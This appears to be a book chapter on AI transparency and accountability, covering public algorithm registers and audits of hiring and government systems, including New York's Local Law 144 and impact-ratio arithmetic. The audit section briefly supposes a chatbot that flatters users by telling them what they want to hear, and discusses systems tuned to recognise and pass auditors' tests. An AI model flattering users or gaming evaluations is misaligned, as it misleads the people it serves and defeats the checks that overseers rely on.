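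A deeper disagreement is whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This position is reasonable for test methods, which go out of date quickly, but less convincing as a reason to give regulators no further power. A developer could truthfully publish that its model is dangerous, release it anyway and still comply with SB 53 if its own framework allowed the release.

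Employees are often the only people who know that a document is false. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. It would not protect a tester who reported that CV Ranker's error rates were invented. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, which would include a false technical file for a hiring tool once the high-risk requirements apply.

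## Public registers of algorithms

Documentation is of little use to people who don't know that a system exists. An algorithm register lists the automated systems in use, with a standard entry for each. This should save outsiders from guessing what to ask, as the MP Ben Spencer had to when he questioned the Department for Work and Pensions.

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. The Netherlands launched a national one in December 2022, after the SyRI case and the childcare benefits affair. Most governments have been slower. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three had a mandatory list of uses, and another ten had lists that agencies could contribute to voluntarily.

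### From an entry to a question

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for entries and a website on which to publish them. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public impact or that deal directly with the public, but generally not tools for internal analysis. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that a senior official in each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its entries. Nobody outside the organisation verifies them, and a body that reports nothing faces no penalty.

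Each entry has a short summary and a longer technical part. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published an entry for DARAT, a tool for assessing the risk of further domestic abuse.

| Part of the entry | What the police published | A question a reader could ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helping officers grade the risk of future harmful incidents | May an officer overrule the grade? |
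| Stage | Pre-deployment | Has use begun since then? |
| Data | The sources used to build the tool | How reliable are those records? |
| Risk factors | A list of 46 | Which of them count most? |
| Impact assessment | A promise to provide one before deployment | Where is it? |

Pi and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the police had neither added the assessment nor updated their plans for the tool. Only research by Amnesty International UK revealed that the forces had put DARAT on hold.

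A charity for abuse victims could have asked for the missing assessment by writing to the address in the template's contact field or by sending a freedom of information request, which British authorities must normally answer within 20 working days. The government's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lets readers filter entries by organisation, function and stage. It has a feedback form about the service but no procedure for contesting a decision. A woman who thought the police had underestimated the danger to her would have to complain to the force, and she could not learn from the entry whether a tool had graded her case.

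An authority can also refuse to release a document that a reader requests. In the United States, PEER, a group for public employees working on environmental protection, and a partner organisation asked the Environmental Protection Agency for its impact assessments of "high-impact" AI tools. The agency refused, and PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced their appeal in September. Publishing such assessments with the register entries would avoid these disputes. Canada's rules already require authorities to publish impact assessments for automated decisions.

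### How the main registers differ

Das and Guha collected 8,368 entries covering 72 countries in mid-2026. The table uses their counts for the Netherlands, the UK and the US. The Chinese figure comes from Pi and colleagues, and the Canadian one from *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026).

| Register | Whose systems it lists | Entries | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | National and local public bodies | 1,507 (mid-2026) | Reporting is voluntary |
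| UK | Mainly central government | 133 (mid-2026) | Few local bodies take part |
| Canada | Federal departments and agencies | 409 (November 2025) | Little on how staff use the results |
| United States | Federal agencies | 3,611 (mid-2026) | Many empty fields |
| China | Companies with services for the public | 5,822 (November 2025) | The public sees only basic facts |

These totals don't show which country uses the most AI. The Dutch register has eleven times as many entries as the British one, but it includes municipalities, while the British duty applies to central government and certain national bodies. Registers also differ in whether one entry stands for a system, a project or a use.

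Cath and Jansen found that the two pioneering city registers listed mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing (cited in Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*).

The Dutch national template has four parts: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Organisations describe their data in free text, so readers may not be able to tell the data that trained a model from the data it processes every day. A template from the Eurocities network, which involved nine cities, has a required field for training data and an optional one for bias. Neither template has a place for a model card or datasheet, although a link to one would take specialists from the short entry to the technical details.

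American federal agencies began publishing yearly inventories under a 2020 executive order, and Congress required them by law two years later. Defence and intelligence agencies are largely exempt. A 2022 law requires New York City agencies to report each year the algorithmic tools they used in the previous calendar year. Annual reporting is easy to administer, but a tool that an agency adopts in January can stay off the list for more than a year.

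China's filing system, known as Beian, mainly serves the regulator. A company must register a recommendation algorithm, chatbot or other service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. It submits a security self-assessment on a template for that type of algorithm, and developers of large models must also supply material such as test questions and lists of blocked keywords. The regulator can keep an unregistered service off the market. Companies must report changes within ten working days, whereas British bodies have no fixed deadline and decide for themselves which changes are substantive.

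The Chinese public sees only the algorithm's name, category, owner, product, purpose and filing number. The regulator releases these facts in batches of Word documents, which readers have to combine themselves. Pi and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot observe how officials check what companies submit. The state has strong powers to demand information, but citizens have little means of judging how it uses them.

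### The EU database and the systems that providers exempt

The database required by the EU's AI Act will cover both companies and governments. Providers must register high-risk systems for most of the uses the Act lists before putting them on the market. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems, but private deployers need not. If Dun & Bradstreet's scoring system counts as high-risk AI, the Austrian phone customer could find it in the database, but the database would not show that her phone operator relied on it.

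Peljto and colleagues found no working public database in February 2026, and the high-risk rules for listed uses don't apply until December 2027.

The 2026 amendments nearly removed the database entries for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, even though their use is on the Act's list. A provider may make this judgement if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. The original Act required the provider to document the judgement and register the system anyway. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement.

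The EU's data protection bodies advised against the change because it would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* describes a joint letter of protest from 60 civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals. The European Parliament and the member states kept the duty, a reversal that Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* attributes to the data protection bodies' objections. Providers will have to supply less information than the original Act required, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, but they must still document why they consider the system exempt.

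The legislature was right to keep the registration requirement for exempted systems. Suppose a company sells welfare offices a tool that sorts incoming letters by urgency, and decides that the tool is exempt because it only does preparatory work. If the tool puts appeals at the bottom of the pile, people may lose benefits for months, and the company's judgement was wrong. When every exempted system has an entry, a regulator can list all those used in welfare and check a sample, instead of waiting for complaints from people who may not know that a tool was involved. The company has to write down its reasoning anyway, so a short entry takes little extra work.

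### Systems that never reach the register

Voluntary reporting leaves the largest gaps. A 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no algorithms. Some may have had nothing to report, but a reader can't tell them apart from those that chose not to take part. Requiring every public body to file a return, even if only to state that it uses no such systems, could solve this.

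A formal duty does not guarantee entries either. According to its guidance on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the British government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard. That November, the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the announcement. A parliamentary committee counted 33 entries in January 2025.

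The government then promised to publish entries by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools it had identified in its departments by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government kept this promise and that the register had 125 entries by April 2026. This progress followed public criticism. But the promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, and the departments identified which of their own tools were relevant. In February 2026 a minister was still describing a "phased mandatory rollout", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

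Coverage of local bodies is thinner. The search page lists nine local councils and three police forces, although England alone has more than 300 councils.

A register that defines AI narrowly can omit harmful systems even when everyone complies. Peljto and colleagues note that the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give linear and logistic regression, two long-established statistical methods, as examples of methods outside the definition of AI. Simple rules written by people may fall outside it too, so a register limited to AI might have omitted SyRI's points system. The British standard avoids this problem by covering "algorithmic tools" of any complexity, and about 10% of its entries describe rule-based classification systems.

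Registers often make exemptions for the most sensitive areas. In the EU database, entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that the public cannot see. The British guidance allows organisations to withhold information that could prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, endanger health and safety, or help people game a process. Police have good reasons to hide the exact signals that trigger an investigation, but these reasons rarely justify hiding that a tool exists, what it is for and who is responsible for it. Hampshire and Thames Valley police published a list of 46 risk factors for DARAT, so a blanket exemption for policing seems broader than necessary.

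Comparing a register with a separate list gives some idea of how much the register omits. Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection covering many European countries. It held 135 British entries, but they could verify only six in the UK's own register, which had 133 entries. They matched nine of 168 entries for the Netherlands and 48 of 65 for Norway. Differences in names, dates and scope probably hid some matches, and omitting a system outside a register's scope does not break the rules. Even so, a researcher who relied on the British register alone would miss many publicly known uses.

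### What the entries reveal and omit

Das and colleagues read all 409 entries in Canada's first federal register, which the government released in November 2025. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, stage, capabilities, data sources, results and any personal data it uses. The researchers counted the answers where they could, then coded what the written descriptions conveyed about data, uncertainty, staff training and human judgement.

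| Finding | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Intended for government employees | 86% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Built within government | 43% |
| Built by outside vendors | 38% |
| Data sources not specified | 24% |
| Using personal information | 21% |

The entries therefore reveal a good deal about the government's use of AI as a whole, but much less about how individual systems affect people. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool ranks and flags travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a match. A traveller stopped because of a similar name could learn that the tool exists, but not whether an officer must confirm a match before stopping someone.

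Many entries also leave out the mistakes a system might make. Some describe the system as a pilot or an experiment, so readers at least know that its performance is uncertain. Others emphasise accuracy and speed, or describe tasks such as classification without mentioning that classifiers make errors.

The register does not list Chinook, a system the immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications, by name. It may be listed under another description, or the department may not regard it as AI. In either case, applicants and lawyers who know it as Chinook cannot find it.

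The researchers conclude that the register presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as part of decisions that people can contest. This interpretation fits Fuzzy Search better than it fits most of the register, which consists largely of internal aids such as chatbots and transcription software. Staff may also have been trained even if an entry doesn't mention it. A better design would keep entries short for harmless tools and require error rates, review procedures and a link to the impact assessment for tools that affect people's rights. Such links are rare. Das and colleagues cite a separate count of 303 automated tools in Canada, only 4% of which had publicly available government assessments, though some may not have needed one.

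Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues examined its two nearest equivalents. One is MaKI, a federal "marketplace of AI opportunities" for public administration, which in May 2026 listed 115 active systems and 205 others that were planned, in development or being phased out. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists 1,305 AI projects, mostly in research and industry. The researchers turned the requirements in a published proposal for a German register into checklists and marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, not fulfilled or impossible to check from outside.

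Both platforms did reasonably well on basic descriptions but poorly on risk. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers analysed, without explanation. Neither platform lets citizens comment on individual entries. The researchers also found no systems from the Federal Criminal Police or the federal police, despite credible reports that law enforcement uses AI.

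The comparison is somewhat harsh. MaKI exists mainly to help officials find and reuse one another's systems, and participation is voluntary. As the researchers acknowledge, the checklist also gives a missing logo the same weight as missing results from a fundamental rights assessment. The empty fields are still a serious failing, because someone had already decided that the information belonged there.

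Das and Guha found similar weaknesses internationally. They sorted the information requested in 16 national and international sources into 23 fields. All 16 sources included the system's name and the responsible organisation. Only two included risks, two included external evaluation, and one, the US federal inventory, included how to appeal.

The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies filled in only 55% of them, and they often left the appeal field blank. Argentina's register had five fields, all complete. A typical American entry would still have 11 or 12 completed fields, about twice as many as an Argentine one, so judging registers by completion rate alone favours governments that ask for little. A blank can also be useful if it prompts a journalist to ask why an agency has no appeal procedure, but readers need to know whether it means "none", "unknown" or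 "withheld".

Missing information about performance is the hardest gap to excuse. In the invented welfare example, four out of five suspensions were mistaken. A register entry stating that the tool "helps caseworkers prioritise claims" would be true, but nobody reading it would suspect that most suspensions were wrong.

### Who uses registers

Oversight authorities and watchdog groups in the Netherlands told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use to them, and only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Ordinary people are even less likely to consult a register. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. Someone who doesn't suspect that an algorithm is involved has no reason to search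 a register, so a register cannot replace notifying the people affected.

Journalists and campaigners use registers, including to see what has been left out of them. The *Guardian* could report that departments were ignoring the British standard because their entries were missing from a public list. Amnesty International UK used entries from the British register in its 2025 investigation of predictive policing.

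A large number of entries can also reveal patterns, even if each contains little detail. Pi and colleagues found that generative AI accounted for about 87% of China's filings and that 76% of the registered organisations had filed only one algorithm. DeepSeek first appeared in the filings in June 2024, seven months before the release of the language model that made it famous. Canada's register names vendors, so Das and colleagues could count 46 systems involving Microsoft. Procurement officials could use such entries to see how much the government depends on one supplier, or to ask another department how a product performed before buying it.

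The Canadian government published its register partly to encourage this kind of coordination and reduce duplication. The entries show that several departments have adopted or adapted the same chatbot, CANChat. Registration can also change behaviour before anyone reads the entries. Nieuwenhuizen, who called registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", found that filling in an entry made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

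This internal benefit is a good reason to keep registers even when few outsiders read them, but it depends on timing. Officials who have to state a system's legal basis before launch can still stop the project, but if they do so two years later, they will be tempted to justify it. A government could therefore forbid its departments to use a tool that affects the public until its entry is complete and online. China already requires companies to register their systems before launch. A department would only have to publish the entry, not get a regulator's approval, and the police could not have put DARAT into service while the impact assessment was missing.

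## Audits and inspections

Most of the information in registers and model cards comes from the organisations whose systems they describe. An audit, which is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, can reveal whether that information is accurate. Anyone from the developer's own staff to a hostile journalist can carry one out. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) listed 438 people and 189 organisations working on such audits or closely related subjects. It warned that "audit" had no clear definition, so outsiders could hardly verify a claim that a product had been audited.

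### The steps of an audit

Suppose a warehouse company in New York uses software to decide which applicants to interview, and an auditor examines the software for bias against women.

| Step | In this case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor examines a year of decisions on warehouse jobs | Managers often overrule the software, but nobody examines their choices |
| Criteria | The software should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men | The company picks a test it knows it will pass |
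| Access | The company supplies its records, and the software's provider lets the auditor submit test applications | The company leaves out unfavourable records |
| Tests | The auditor compares selection rates, then submits pairs of applications that differ only in a career break | There are too few applicants to tell bias from chance |
| Report | The auditor states the findings, the methods and the access received | The company publishes only the flattering parts |
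| Correction | The company changes the software, and the auditor tests it again | Nobody has to do anything |

Without a pass mark, an auditor can report measurements but cannot conclude whether a system passes. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes financial auditing as its model, in which the auditor must reach a conclusion about the accounts.

Problems can take years to correct even when an audit makes clear recommendations. In August 2026 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on the city's use of AI (McDonough, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

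### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its system. They can see almost everything and fix faults before launch, but their employer decides whether anyone else learns the results. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recall that around 2017 Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts provoking angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

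In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires an outside firm and agrees the scope with it. The firm brings a fresh view and often specialist skills, but it depends on its client for data and payment. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), an account of an audit at the Dutch student finance agency DUO, points out that auditors don't always have to disclose their reports, which makes it harder for others to learn from them.

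A regulatory audit, or inspection, doesn't need the organisation's consent. One example is the Dutch Data Protection Authority's investigation of the childcare benefits affair. The value of such an audit depends on the regulator's legal powers and on having staff who can use them.

Journalists, researchers and campaigners carry out adversarial audits, usually without the organisation's cooperation. They may create fictitious users, known as "sock puppets", to see how a website treats different people, or work from public records, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. These auditors choose their own questions and can publish what they find. But they often have little access to the system and may misread it, as Rudin argues ProPublica did.

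Researchers use the term "third-party audit" differently, so it does not show who paid the auditor. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, use it for audits by independent firms that employers hire, while Cen and Alur reserve it for audits by people or bodies the organisation has not hired, such as journalists and regulators.

### What each level of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access.

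| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs | That a particular failure exists | Whether other failures exist, and their causes |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible output | How close the system came to a different output | Most of the internal workings |
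| White-box | Inspect the whole model and retrain it | Which concepts the model represents, and which hidden abilities retraining can bring out | Why the developer built it this way, and how customers use it |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and internal test results, and get help from staff | Where a fault came from, and what the developer knew | How the finished model behaves, unless the auditor can also test it |

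An auditor with black-box access to the warehouse company's software could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether they include a career break. If the applications with the break score lower, the auditor has found a fault. If they don't, the software could still penalise something the auditor didn't think to vary, such as membership of a women's sports club.

White-box access could provide broader evidence than conversations with a model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but can only try so many conversations. If no method could identify which kind of user the chatbot was answering from its internal state, that would be stronger evidence that it treats both groups alike. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques are still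 imperfect.

Cen and Alur argue that any audit needs at least black-box access. The same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only the data cannot tell how the final product behaves. Testing the product directly avoids this problem, and the same test can work on competing products without exposing their designs. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without taking the engine apart.

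Cars also show a weakness of this approach, which is that companies can cheat on the tests. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that developers who know an auditor's tests can adjust a system to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur write that black-box audit results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the version customers use and the developer cannot recognise the tests.

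The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the question. Black-box tests can be enough to prove that a hiring tool penalises career breaks, but proving that the provider knew this requires access to documents and staff. An auditor who receives only a file of past decisions has less than black-box access, because they cannot test the system on their own cases.

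Companies object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis remotely without being able to copy the model, though the design of such systems is still an open research problem. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements would add legal penalties for leaks. Employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

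### Local Law 144

New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotion in the city. They must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity every year
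- publish a summary of the results on their website
- tell candidates in advance that they will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses

The notice must also explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, but the employer does not have to grant the request unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Three choices in the law's design limit its reach. First, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies. According to Groves and colleagues, software companies and large employers lobbied for a narrow definition.

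The law places the duties on employers, although the companies that sell the software usually hold the data and the model. It also sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish results that show severe bias and keep using the tool.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose the warehouse company's software selects 48 of 120 men and 24 of 100 women. The selection rates are 48 ÷ 120 = 0.40 for men and 24 ÷ 100 = 0.24 for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60, and the men's is 1.

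American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not mention it, but a ratio of 0.60 could still help a rejected applicant sue.

Small samples make the ratio unreliable. If the software had selected 2 of 5 men and 6 of 25 women, the women's ratio would also be 0.60. If it had rejected one more man, the men's rate would have been 0.20, so women would have had the higher rate and the men's ratio would have been 0.83.

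Even with the original 220 applicants, the women's ratio is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.40 to 0.91. Cen and Alur compare this kind of uncertainty to the burden of proof in court. With these figures, a regulator required to show that the true ratio is below 0.8 would fail, and so would a company required to show that it is at least 0.8.

Missing data can matter even more. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all were women and the software rejected all of them, the women's selection rate would be 24 ÷ 150 = 0.16 and the ratio 0.40. If it selected all of them instead, the rate would be 74 ÷ 150 = 0.49 and the ratio 1.23.

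Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated similar bounds for published audits in *Auditing the Audits*. Of these audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the audits that gave the number of such applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure assumes the extreme case, in which everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

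The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. CV Ranker, the invented tool whose model card appeared earlier, recommended 380 of 1,000 women and 442 of 1,000 men. Its impact ratio for women is 0.86, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the tool misses qualified women more often than qualified men. Software that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the ratio is appealing because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who was qualified.

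For tools that score applicants, the measure under the law is the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers use the median as their cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if an employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33.

The results don't cover people outside the tested categories. The law does not require tests by age, disability or pregnancy, so iTutorGroup's software could have achieved a perfect ratio while rejecting older applicants. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would abolish this exception. Doing only that would produce many ratios based on a handful of people, so it would be better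 to also combine several years of data for small groups and publish the numbers used to calculate each ratio.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
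|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The missing documents don't prove that the others broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might send notices only after people apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

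Applicants would have learned little even from the documents that the students found. None of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned what types of data the tool used. One employer published an audit along with a long statement that the law did not cover its tool.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld low ones. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and auditors reported that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. A year of fines for one violation would cost at most $547,500, while publishing a low ratio could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. Since April 2025, when an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, the main legal risk has been private lawsuits.

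Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, published up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and most ratios were still above 0.8.

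Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tools. The law allows invented "test data" when there are too few real records. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit measured the random numbers rather than the software. Other audits combined data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the report.

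### Auditors' difficulties and the city's enforcement

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on Local Law 144 audits or knew the field well. Auditors constantly had difficulty getting data. Software companies cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with them. The same auditor said it would be easy to pick records that gave excellent results. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

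Interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for audits, some carried them out, some advised on reducing bias and some certified other people's audits. A few employers had another department do the audit and described it as independent.

The law had some benefits. Auditors said it had made their clients think about how they used AI, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. The published audits don't show whether discrimination fell.

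The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings:

- The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.
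- The city's telephone hotline sent 75% of test calls about hiring tools to the wrong place, so they never reached the department.
- The department did not use its own enforcement manual for these reviews or consult the city's technology office.

A system based on complaints was always likely to work poorly, because applicants who receive no notice don't know they have anything to complain about. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

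Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The department will still have to divide its attention between hiring tools and the many other consumer and workplace laws it enforces. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is working on a wider strategy, but neither the study nor the strategy gives applicants new rights.

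### European audits and inspections

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire auditors, who report every year on whether the company has met its duties under the act. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or explain why it won't.

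The AI Act relies less on outside auditors, since most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. Once the high-risk requirements apply, a national authority can demand full access to the documentation and the data used to train and test a system. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
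|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Auditor hired by the employer | Auditor hired by the platform | National authority |
| Main criteria | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The platform's legal duties | Requirements on data, accuracy, oversight and risk |
| Access | Not specified | Relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Documents and data; code as a last resort |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Report, without confidential parts | No general duty to publish the file |
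| Correction | None required | Follow the recommendations or explain why not | The authority can order changes or withdraw the system |

The European audit rules give auditors clearer rights than New York's law does, but their criteria are harder to apply. Anyone can recalculate an impact ratio, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a platform has done enough to reduce risks to elections. The AI Act gives authorities the strongest powers of the three but doesn't require them to use those powers on any particular system, so a hiring tool could stay on the market for years without an inspection.

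The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to a model, including its source code, through a remote connection or other technical means, and can fine a provider that refuses.

### Auditors for the leading AI companies

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside audits of the leading companies' private models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, mostly limited to black-box tests. The EU's Code of Practice now commits companies that sign its safety chapter to using independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find qualified ones. California's SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside assessors.

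On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

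The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An audit of internal controls can establish that a company followed its own safety procedures, but not that the procedures make its models safe. To be useful to outsiders, the standards would have to specify what access auditors get, which findings they must publish, and whether they may report a serious danger to the government without the company's permission.

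### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient competitor. Some auditors also sell advice, and may then have to judge the results of their own work. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that advice was more lucrative than audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor awarded passes for various standards even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which it had awarded a fail. This does not prove that the auditor was lenient, since clients may have kept bad results private.

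One interviewee argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. That is a good reason for companies to get help preparing for an audit, but a firm other than the auditor can provide it. The Digital Services Act bars auditors who have provided related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, limits them to ten consecutive years with the same platform and forbids fees that depend on the result.

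Accreditation would let a public body set standards of competence and exclude firms that fall below them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of listed companies in the United States. This can remove incompetent auditors without making the rest independent of the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, was licensed and respected, but in 2000 it earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron collapsed.

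Legislators could also make auditors liable to people harmed by a careless report. If rejected applicants could sue an auditing firm, it would be more hesitant to accept a client's guess about how many were women. However, liability would raise the price of audits, and auditors might protect themselves by writing reports so cautious that nobody could rely on them.

The best evidence is for assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that Wright and colleagues cite, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. The researchers made these changes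 together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, and pollution is easier to measure than unfairness. Still, the incentives are similar enough that the approach is worth trying for hiring tools. Employers could pay a fee to the city, which would choose the auditor.

Repeat checks would be useful even where companies still choose their own auditors. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who run audits commercially, propose that regulators fully re-examine a small, random share of audited systems. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies suggests that a second check can find much that the first one missed.

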